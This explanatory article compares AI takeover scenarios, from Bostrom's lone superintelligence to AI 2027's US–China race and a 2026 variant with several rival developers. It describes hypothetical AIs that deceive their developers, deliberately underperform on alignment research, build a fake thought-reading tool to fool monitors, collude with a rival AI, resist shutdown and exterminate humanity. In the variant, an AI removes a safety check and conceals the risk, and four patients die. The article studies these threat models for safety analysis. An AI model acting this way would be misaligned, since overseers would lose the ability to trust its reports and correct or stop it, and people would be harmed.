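# AI takeover scenarios with several rival developers, 2024 to 2026

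## What did the classic takeover stories assume about rivals?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the future against human wishes, either by force or by gradually capturing the institutions people depend on. Much of the writing about it follows a single AI system from a laboratory computer to control of the planet. In these lone-agent stories, the system acts against humanity and no comparable AI opposes it. Before 2024, some writers had also imagined several competing AI systems, and people were already playing AI races as wargames. The scenarios and wargames of 2024 to 2026 center on rival companies, governments and several AI systems. How much of the older thinking still applies depends on how heavily it relied on the absence of rivals.

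A developer is a company or state project that trains the most advanced AI models. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Compute is the chips and running time available for training and running AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. An aligned system has the goals its developer intended, while a misaligned one has other goals. An adversarially misaligned system is aware of the difference and works against the developer.

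### One machine against everyone

The fullest version of the lone-agent story is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The story has four phases and begins with researchers building a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own intelligence, though at first people do most of the work. Eventually the program becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement then makes it better at improving itself, and its ability rises rapidly in what is called an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965.

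The machine then works in secret. It pretends to be docile, persuades its keepers to give it internet access or hacks its way online, earns or steals money, and recruits people to do physical work for it. It strikes once it no longer needs secrecy. In one of Bostrom's examples, tiny factories that the AI has already spread across the globe all release nerve gas at the same moment. In another, people die because the machine has covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing centres. He warns readers not to dwell on such details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could.

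Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already briefly described the physical steps of a takeover in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his scenario, an AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. He guessed that this would take about a week. After that, he wrote, the AI could potentially rewrite the solar system "unopposed".

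The hiding phase depends on what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. He uses the idea to criticize a natural-sounding safety plan, in which developers test a system in a closed environment and release it if it behaves well. He argues that good behaviour there proves little, because friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to show it. An unfriendly AI might also fail tests on purpose to hide how fast it is improving. Even an AI that doesn't care about its own survival might deceive its programmers. If it expects them to replace it with a successor that has similar goals, it might accept shutdown, or break down in some reassuring way so that the engineers trust the next model more. In all these variants the AI has to fool only humans, and nobody in the passage has a second AI of similar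 ability that could inspect the first.

### Why no rival appears

Bostrom explicitly assumes that the AI has no rivals. It sets out to seize power "in a world in which it has as yet no peers", and his summary repeats that the result holds at least in the absence of intellectual peers and of safety measures that humans arranged beforehand. He explains that an agent's ability to shape the future depends on how its abilities compare with those of agents who want something else. Without competitors, its exact level of ability hardly matters above a fairly low threshold, because it can take its time and acquire whatever it lacks. The six "superpowers" he gives his AI (improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money) are also relative to other nearby agents, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*. A modest head start in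 any of them therefore guarantees much less when the AI has rivals.

The classic stories do not treat states as peers of the first superintelligence either. In the earlier *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected it to quickly develop almost any technology then foreseeable, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

Bostrom expects the leading project to have no close rivals because he expects a fast takeoff, the rise from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. He argues that the length of the takeoff affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, two projects will almost never be going through it at once. If it lasts decades, several will be, and none may ever gain an overwhelming lead. For the cases in between, he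 gives an example in which takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI itself drives most of it, and explosive for the last three. The leader then finishes three months before the follower reaches the explosive phase.

In the example, the leader is six months ahead and the explosion takes three months, so the follower never starts its own. With a one-month lead, the follower would be two months into its explosion when the leader finished, and one month from finishing. Bostrom's history of arms and space races covers six technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads. He puts the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, so the history does not settle which case to expect.

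A lead can also be measured in either time or number of ideas. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage) contains a simple model in which a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps its ideas secret, each project's stock of ideas grows exponentially. If the stocks double every six months, a rival six months behind always has half as many ideas as the leader. It stays six months behind, but the number of ideas it lacks keeps growing. If projects publish or leak their ideas, the gap narrows.

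*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes a stronger claim about the growth curve. It compares a fixed investment in a bond, whose total returns grow linearly (y = mt), with reinvesting the returns in more bonds, which gives dy/dt = my and exponential growth. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would have a chain of such feedback loops. Yudkowsky expected it either to fizzle out or to "go FOOM", since a pace that humans could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. One commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast. That seems right. Under plain exponential growth, a follower keeps a fixed fraction of the leader's ability, as in the model with secret ideas. The leader pulls away completely only if growth is faster than exponential, which Yudkowsky suspected but did not derive.

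In his chapter for the Oxford volume, Yudkowsky argued that sharp jumps in intelligence would create a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some key threshold of intelligence. He thought such jumps were the most likely case, though he admitted he could not calculate the probability. Without them, he wrote, the task would be to make a majority of AIs friendly. He also considered a world in which people keep building AIs and any single bad one could cause a global catastrophe. He thought this unlikely, but hopeless if true, and compared it to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. In his account, then, additional AIs help only if the good ones can stop the bad ones.

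Bostrom also leaves out rivalry within the AI. Human conspirators have to fear one another. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then turn on the remaining twenty-five, and so on, which gives everyone a reason to keep the existing rules. He argues that an AI that is a single unified agent does not face this problem and has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

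### The five classic conclusions

Lone-agent stories lead to five conclusions:

1. One system gets far ahead of all others.
2. It behaves well until it is strong enough to win.
3. It needs no allies and bargains with nobody.
4. Humans cannot mount an effective defence.
5. The winner's goals alone settle the future.

The classic takeover argument depends most on the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) lists this "first mover thesis" as the opening premise in its reconstruction of Bostrom's argument. The other two premises are that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources and remove threats. Without the first mover thesis, these two still describe a dangerous machine, but one that may have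 to contend with others. The claim that a weak AI may behave well to hide unwelcome goals depends least on the thesis, since such an AI has reason to hide them from humans whether or not it has competitors.

Critics questioned early on whether one project would have such a large lead. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky over sudden takeoff in late 2008, an exchange known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. After Bostrom's book appeared, Hanson criticized its takeoff chart on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The chart shows one project climbing past two flat lines, one for a typical adult with today's tools and one for humanity as a whole. Hanson inferred that the lines could stay flat only if the project shared nothing and everyone else's tools barely improved in the meantime.

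In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, members discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump could produce a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the alternative, a slow takeoff in which political and economic competition among many actors largely decides the outcome.

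Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took a different view in the same reading-group thread. Members had been arguing over whether Cortés and Pizarro really conquered empires with a few hundred men, given how many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too. Its takeover might look like a third world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. This scenario still has a single AI, but no longer assumes that it needs no allies.

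Bostrom also wrote a chapter on worlds with several superintelligences. He thought one of them might still win later through a second technological leap, in which a lead of a few days would be enough. Alternatively, they might sign a treaty and jointly oversee the design of an independent agency strong enough to enforce it. In newer scenarios, that agency is an AI called Consensus-1, which rival AIs design together to enforce their bargain.

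### What had changed by 2024

Bostrom wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer, and he would not rule out a lone hacker. The leading models turned out to need enormous compute. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between the United States and China in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, holds the lead. It puts GPT-4's training at 2×10²⁵ FLOP and says OpenBrain's new data centres can train a model with 10²⁸, five hundred times as much. Only a few organisations can pay for that, and they have stayed close together. *AI 2027* places the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and combines several strong Chinese projects, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, into one fictional DeepCent. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two American rivals only one month behind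 OpenBrain, because several companies really were competing for the lead when 2026 began. Bostrom's worked example no longer produces a clear winner when the gap is that small.

Governments had also begun to pay attention. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, though he expected states to nationalise any project they believed was close to takeoff. By the time Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, the United States had imposed broad export controls on AI chips.

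Bostrom imagined a single agent with perfectly loyal parts, but a developer that holds a model's weights can now run as many copies as its compute allows, each working on something different. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI* quotes, describes billions of vastly superhuman agents running by the end of the decade. It is an open question whether so many agents would behave like Bostrom's single one.

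The newer scenarios are detailed on purpose. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as so much detail allowed, and that gaming out a specific hypothesis is valuable even when it is unlikely. *AI 2027* has two endings. In the Race ending, according to the essay *Superintelligence review*, an AI decides by 2030 that humanity is in its way and wipes it out with a new weapon. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. Tabletop exercises, wargames in which people play the companies, governments and AIs while a facilitator decides the results, have no fixed ending.

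| Scenario or exercise | Date | Author | Developers | Do rival AIs deal with each other? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-mover story | 2008 | Yudkowsky | One that matters | No | The first AI past the threshold decides everything |
| Four-phase takeover | 2014 | Bostrom | One | No, it has no peers | The AI strikes and remakes the Earth for its own goals |
| Several superintelligences | 2014 | Bostrom | Several | Possibly, through a treaty with a jointly designed enforcer | Open: a treaty, continued rivalry or a late winner |
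| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | One US leader, US followers, one Chinese rival | Yes, through Consensus-1 | Race: AI wipes out humanity. Slowdown: OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned model |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* | 2026 | AI Futures Project | Four, three of them American | Yes, through Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 enforces the AIs' bargain |
| Recent tabletop exercises | 2024–2026 | Various organisers | Set by the organisers | Up to the players | Differs from game to game |

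## How does a race between two countries lead to takeover in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, an American company, OpenBrain, builds the AI that takes over. A Chinese project, DeepCent, is close behind. DeepCent never overtakes OpenBrain, and its AI does nothing of consequence until 2028. Before then, DeepCent matters because Americans fear it. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's executives and the White House have good reason to suspect that their best model is working against them, but they keep using it because they expect to lose to China if they stop.

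### Starting positions and the theft of Agent-2

When the story begins in mid-2025, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. A year later, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has roughly 12% of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years out of date.

OpenBrain uses its advantage to build AIs that do AI research, and AI 2027 tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company improves its methods as much in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its normal pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 with Agent-1 in early 2026 and 3 with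 Agent-2 in January 2027. Since each model helps build the next, a company that is ahead tends to pull further ahead.

China's General Secretary responds by nationalising AI research. He merges the country's best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. His intelligence agencies prepare to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

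In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait for Agent-2 and steal it in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy around 4% of the model file from each, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic. The theft takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network detects the transfer and alerts the company, but too late. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because 40% of China's AI compute is already at the Tianwan site, which has no outside connections. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

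The theft gives DeepCent a model that can triple its research speed, but DeepCent has too little compute to keep up with OpenBrain. By August, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent has 10%. American companies, including OpenBrain, have 70% in total. DeepCent is now two months behind, and its AI multiplies its research speed by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain. It has also lost its last spy, so it will have to train its own models.

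| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's compute relative to DeepCent's | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 3 | Not given | 2 times | Steals Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2 times | Two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | Not given | Not given | Not given | Three months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Not given | Not given | 5 times | Level |
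| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | 150 | 5 times | Slightly behind |

OpenBrain's American competitors together hold half the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent, but do almost nothing with it. In July 2027 they release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. They realise they are losing and lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the President already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, a cheap version of its latest model that is far better than anything its competitors sell. The trailing companies do nothing more in the race ending, and their AIs play no part in either ending. This is hard to believe of companies with so much compute, and AI Futures Project gave OpenBrain two strong American competitors in its 2026 variant.

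The theft also changes how Washington thinks about AI. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and by August the White House has drawn up three contingency plans. The first would use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law that lets the government direct private industry, to give the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain. The second is for strikes on Chinese data centres. The third, handled by a much smaller group, covers what to do if an AI goes rogue. The group mainly worries that the AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary, as Cortés allied with the Aztecs' local enemies. China wants an arms control treaty because it is losing the race, but American diplomats turn it down.

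### Why people keep using an AI they suspect

Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of work every week. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times faster than it would be without AI. It would be faster still if the researchers had enough compute to test all their ideas.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training was meant to make it honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the process can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. As a result, Agent-4 likes making research progress and puts up with its rules the way a profit-seeking executive puts up with regulations. Its predecessor, Agent-3, was also misaligned, but it only tried to look good to its overseers and had no plan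 against them. The copies of Agent-4, acting together, know that their goals differ from OpenBrain's and are willing to deceive the company to achieve them.

Bostrom's AI gets onto the internet by persuasion or hacking, but Agent-4 does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it seems trustworthy. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that this could be wrong, partly because an AI caught trying to escape may not suffer much for it. A company in a race might apply a few hasty fixes to the copies it still has and carry on. OpenBrain does roughly this when it catches Agent-4 doing something other than trying to escape.

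Agent-4 has been deliberately doing poor work on the small share of alignment research that might expose it or correct its goals. It also plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, their performance on some alignment tasks improves. Noise should make an AI worse at something it is trying to do well, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back. Researchers also use probes, which look for signs of particular thoughts in a model's internal activity, and these show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

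Neither result proves anything alone, because probes give false alarms and AIs often respond strangely to small changes. The safety team's third argument is that models it made misaligned on purpose stayed misaligned through training and hid it. This shows that OpenBrain's methods would probably miss real misalignment, but not that Agent-4 is misaligned. Other people at the company reply that Agent-4 can't do much harm anyway on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it.

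The evidence against Agent-4 would be clearer if people could read its thoughts. Since Agent-3, OpenBrain's models have reasoned partly in long lists of numbers that humans can't interpret, because this is more efficient than reasoning in English. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the scenario will be too pessimistic. Fear of China might then have less influence, because nobody could use doubts about the evidence as a reason to continue.

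The race with China is also part of the reason OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. The danger of Chinese infiltration is great, and Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker. Agent-4 is therefore guarding the servers it runs on, even though people now suspect it.

OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a safer, even if less capable, replacement. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European governments, India, Israel, Russia and China call for a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to run OpenBrain jointly.

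Worried researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 could lead to an AI takeover. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead, unless the government attacks the Chinese project or quickly negotiates a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes some extra safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at nearly full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

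At 25 to 50 times the normal pace, OpenBrain's two-month lead is worth roughly four to eight years of ordinary algorithmic research. The committee is right that a pause would still be a serious setback, since DeepCent is also moving very fast. But opponents of a pause overlook the Defense Production Act (DPA) plan that the White House drew up in August for this situation. In the other ending, the government uses that plan and OpenBrain regains its lead. The opponents also overlook China's interest in a treaty. The Americans have a reason to distrust the offer, since a country that is behind has the most to gain from a pause, but they don't test it.

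The committee risks giving up part of its lead over China by shutting down an AI that turns out to be loyal, or losing control of everything by trusting one that isn't. Losing control would be far worse, but losing part of the lead seems certain and immediate. AI 2027 treats it as quite likely that nobody would catch Agent-4 at all. In that case there would be no vote, and a takeover wouldn't depend on fear of China at this point.

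### The race ending

OpenBrain edits the document that sets out how its models should behave and briefly retrains Agent-4. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals don't change. Agent-4 now has to make a smarter successor share its goals, the same problem OpenBrain had. OpenBrain had about ten alignment researchers with access to its most secret work, plus copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they couldn't trust, while Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself working at 60 times human speed. Agent-4 doesn't try to sort out its own tangle of different drives. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats.

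OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because running Agent-3 or Agent-4 would cost more than running Agent-5. Agent-4 also monitors Agent-5 but is secretly on its side. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test and then reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

The committee is delighted with Agent-5 and lets it work on defence research, lobbying and cyberattacks against China. DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are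 winning?" and he agrees. The small lead was a reason not to stop in October, and a month later the larger lead is too, so it is hard to see what gap would have led to a pause.

Agent-5 then becomes an adviser to Congress, the Cabinet and the military. AI 2027 doesn't rely on superhuman persuasion, and says the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 gives excellent advice and trades favours, and it breaks rules only when it is very sure that nobody will find out. It could probably attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might still be able to switch it off. It loses very little by waiting, because a delay of a few years hardly changes how much of space it can eventually settle. In hindsight, that December was probably the last month in which humans had a real chance of keeping control.

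DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, enters the scenario in early 2028. It is only slightly superhuman, but it understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. An honest AI would warn the humans, but DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the people of both countries. The intelligence agencies had worried that a rogue AI would ally with a foreign government, but Agent-5 allies with that government's AI without having to leave its data centre.

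Agent-5 then warns the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and offers to design better ones. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. As each country builds weapons, the other country's AI warnings become more accurate. The generals, who had been uneasy about letting AI make military decisions, now accept it. Both governments set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories and ordinary regulations don't apply. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.

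This gives Agent-5 an army and an industrial base with the permission of the humans it later helps to destroy. The AI in Bostrom's story has to build up its forces in secret, but in AI 2027 the race gives people a reason to build them, and companies and investors pay much of the cost.

In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It enforces a deal between the two misaligned AIs, though both countries believe it will look after everyone's interests. Consensus-1 waits until its factories have filled the zones and much of the ocean. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in its way. It secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and drones kill most of the survivors.

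AI 2027 describes the world that Agent-4's goals produce, with laboratories, data centres and bred humanlike creatures that admire the results. It notes in a footnote that the Chinese AI's goals also shaped this world, but omits the details because they didn't seem important. In effect, the second AI causes the takeover to end in a bargain but makes almost no difference to what happens to people.

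### The slowdown ending

In the other ending of AI 2027, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its members' own fears. Two changed votes would switch one ending to the other, and DeepCent is equally close behind in both. In the scenario, the race with China makes stopping harder but not impossible.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated older copies of Agent-4 about its work. All the copies claim the research is too complicated to explain, but they can't coordinate their answers to detailed follow-up questions, and their lies contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read AI thoughts and was hiding this so it could control its successor, and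 OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

The replacement, Safer-1, has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. It is still misaligned, but it thinks in English, so people can see if it starts plotting. DeepCent is catching up quickly, and in November the President uses the DPA to close the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their leaders accept because they get a place in the merged project and don't trust OpenBrain to handle safety alone. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has 70% in all, but the remaining 20% is spread across small clusters or doing essential work. In its account of the August discussions, AI 2027 notes that taking over the companies would be a legal and political nightmare if they resisted.

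After the merger, the executives and officials on the committee control AIs that could help one of them seize power, perhaps through secret instructions that the models would pass on to their successors. A few of them consider trying it. The others insist that every member be able to read everyone's conversations with the AIs, and that the full committee approve any change to the models' rules.

By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown, as the slowdown's opponents predicted, but it now has five times DeepCent's compute. This advantage matters more than it used to, because AIs do all the research on both sides and human ingenuity can no longer make up the difference. China considers going to war to prevent the Americans from pulling ahead.

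Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. They also work out how each country could check that the other was complying. The simplest method is for inspectors to confirm that the chips are switched off, which is reliable but very expensive. Another is to fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that report what they are running. Each country would probably hide a few data centres, but these would be too small to catch up with the large, monitored ones. The engineers think this could work. But neither government wants to appear weak or trusts the devices enough, so they sign nothing.

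OpenBrain solves its alignment problem within about a month. Researchers can read Safer-1's thoughts, so they can see which training methods give it the goals they intended. In January 2028 they use this knowledge to build Safer-2, which is aligned and helps them build and check Safer-3. DeepCent's leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model has similar goals. But they are afraid of falling further behind, so they choose a quick fix that seems likely to work, and it fails. OpenBrain makes the same mistake for the same reason in the race ending.

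OpenBrain's slowdown is short. By February 2028, Safer-3 has an AI research multiplier of 200, well above Agent-4's, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. Safer-3 offers the President a choice between holding back, racing to win and making a deal with China, and he decides to race. By April, OpenBrain has a superintelligent model, Safer-4. Some researchers ask for more time because AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is too close, and tells its AIs to keep designing more capable systems. The decision is much like the one that leads to disaster in the race ending, though this time the AI is aligned.

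In June, American diplomats correctly warn the Chinese government that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick, and they have good reasons to distrust the warning, since it comes from the country that is attacking their computers. They agree to run a set of tests on their own computers, but DeepCent-2 has been handling security there, and the results indicate that it is aligned.

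A month later DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray its government. Safer-4 has more power behind it, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both this agreement and a public peace treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030, DeepCent-2 sabotages the Chinese government's response to mass protests, and a bloodless coup aided by drones brings the government down. A world government follows, which the United States runs in practice.

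Humans survive in this ending, but an AI still overthrows a government that trusted it. The committee that controls Safer-4 might hand power back to elected institutions or keep it permanently, and AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible.

### What the writers claim for it

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story in stages, asking what would happen next, and threw out several complete drafts. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's vote and wrote the ending they thought most likely to leave humans in control.

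The AI 2027 team trusts the first part of the story much more than the rest. For events up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in compute and test scores. After that, AI speeds up its own development, and they think progress through 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. They compare forecasting the period after the vote to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In an introduction that Manuel reprinted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo hopes the scenario will "rhyme with reality". In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

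AI 2027 does not recommend either of its endings. It presents the committee's decision to slow down as the better choice, but criticizes many later choices in that ending and calls the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. The slowdown succeeds through luck, alarming discoveries and decent people winning power struggles. If Safer-2 had taken a year to build, or the AI companies had fought the merger in court, DeepCent could have pulled ahead with a misaligned AI.

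In 2026 the team published the plan it recommends, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China reach a deal that both can verify, and they ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on spreading the benefits. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so", and in the plan companies in several countries advance slowly together. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China asks for a pause and the President refuses. In the slowdown ending, the engineers have a way to verify a pause, but neither government will agree to one.

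## What changes when several companies are nearly level?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors own half the world's AI compute but have almost no effect on events. Steven Veld (2026), a fellow of the AI safety training programme MATS, wrote a variant in which two of them could win. AI Futures Project published it on its blog on 11 January 2026 as *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Lifland and Kokotajlo had a large part in choosing its events, which they broadly agree are at least plausible.

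Veld made two main changes. OpenBrain's closest American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, enter 2027 only one month behind it. Agent-4 also fights back when it expects humans to shut it down.

According to the AI Futures Project, he also made three smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts somewhat more competently, and AIs' skill at persuading and manipulating people matters more. He kept the dates to avoid changing too much at once. He thinks events would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves than on when the improvement starts.

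Five differences still make it hard to tell what the close race contributes. In the scenario's most important event, one company builds a mostly aligned AI. Veld's reasons for this are that more companies are trying and that he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

### Racing to market

At the start of 2027, each American company has its own strength. Elaris sells Elara-1, a very reliable personal assistant that can file taxes or make educational videos. NeuroMorph's Neuro-1 scores highest on nearly every coding test, and OpenBrain's Agent-1 is the best automated researcher. OpenBrain has a one-month lead because it uses Agent-2 in its own research while still training the model. DeepCent is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal Agent-2, as they do in *AI 2027*. DeepCent then turns the stolen model into Deep-1.

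None of the three American companies will slow down, because any that did would lose to the other two. OpenBrain's Agent-3 reasons in numbers that people can't read, as in *AI 2027*, and NeuroMorph quickly copies the method. Elaris tries it too, but finds that the method hides reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score through a trick instead of doing the job. Elaris's customers value its reliability, so it keeps its next model, Elara-2, reasoning in text. By April Elara-2 is mostly aligned, while the other two companies' models are misaligned but mostly follow instructions. Competition gives Elaris a commercial reason to be careful, which OpenBrain doesn't have in *AI 2027* because it has no serious competitor there.

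In May, the companies' boards argue about whether to sell their newest models. Some executives want more time to fix faults and would rather spend scarce compute on research than on customers. Others argue that the first company to sell will get the revenue and investment to pay for new data centres, and they win. The new AIs can do much of software engineering and other remote work. Profits and unemployment rise sharply, and the public turns against AI.

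A hospital network asks Neuro-2 to update a software library that its medication dispensers use. To make the library faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers. Weeks later, the dispensers give extra doses while the system is busy, and four intensive-care patients die. Neuro-2 had earned the most reward in training for speed and had never met the conditions that caused the overdoses, so training never corrected the habit. NeuroMorph's researchers find in Neuro-2's records that it knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers. They are lucky to find this, since Neuro-2 does some of its thinking in a form people can't read.

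Protests break out in several states, and NeuroMorph takes Neuro-2 off the market. The White House sends more federal staff to oversee the companies. Congress passes a bill that requires them to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for security testing and sets aside $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases nothing comparable this early. It keeps Agent-2 for its own research, and only a small group at the company, a few dozen officials and the Chinese spies have full knowledge of the model. Academics, politicians and journalists go on underestimating AI, partly because so few people can use the newest models. When OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, 60% of Americans disapprove of the company and 25% approve, but the White House responds mainly with job training and unemployment insurance. The public is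 angry in both stories, but in Veld's the anger focuses on four deaths and a particular AI, and Congress acts.

### What the companies spend on safety

The accident changes NeuroMorph more than it changes OpenBrain. NeuroMorph's safety team discovers that its models had seemed to cheat less largely because they had become better at hiding it. The company raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 4% to 9% and improves its probes for detecting deception. Elaris spends 7%. OpenBrain, the leader, spends 3%, even after the deaths and despite rumours that Agent-3 is only pretending to be aligned.

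NeuroMorph spends the largest share but doesn't end up with the most trustworthy model. Its new Neuro-3 seems better, but the model's misalignment may only have become subtler. The company uses Neuro-3 internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

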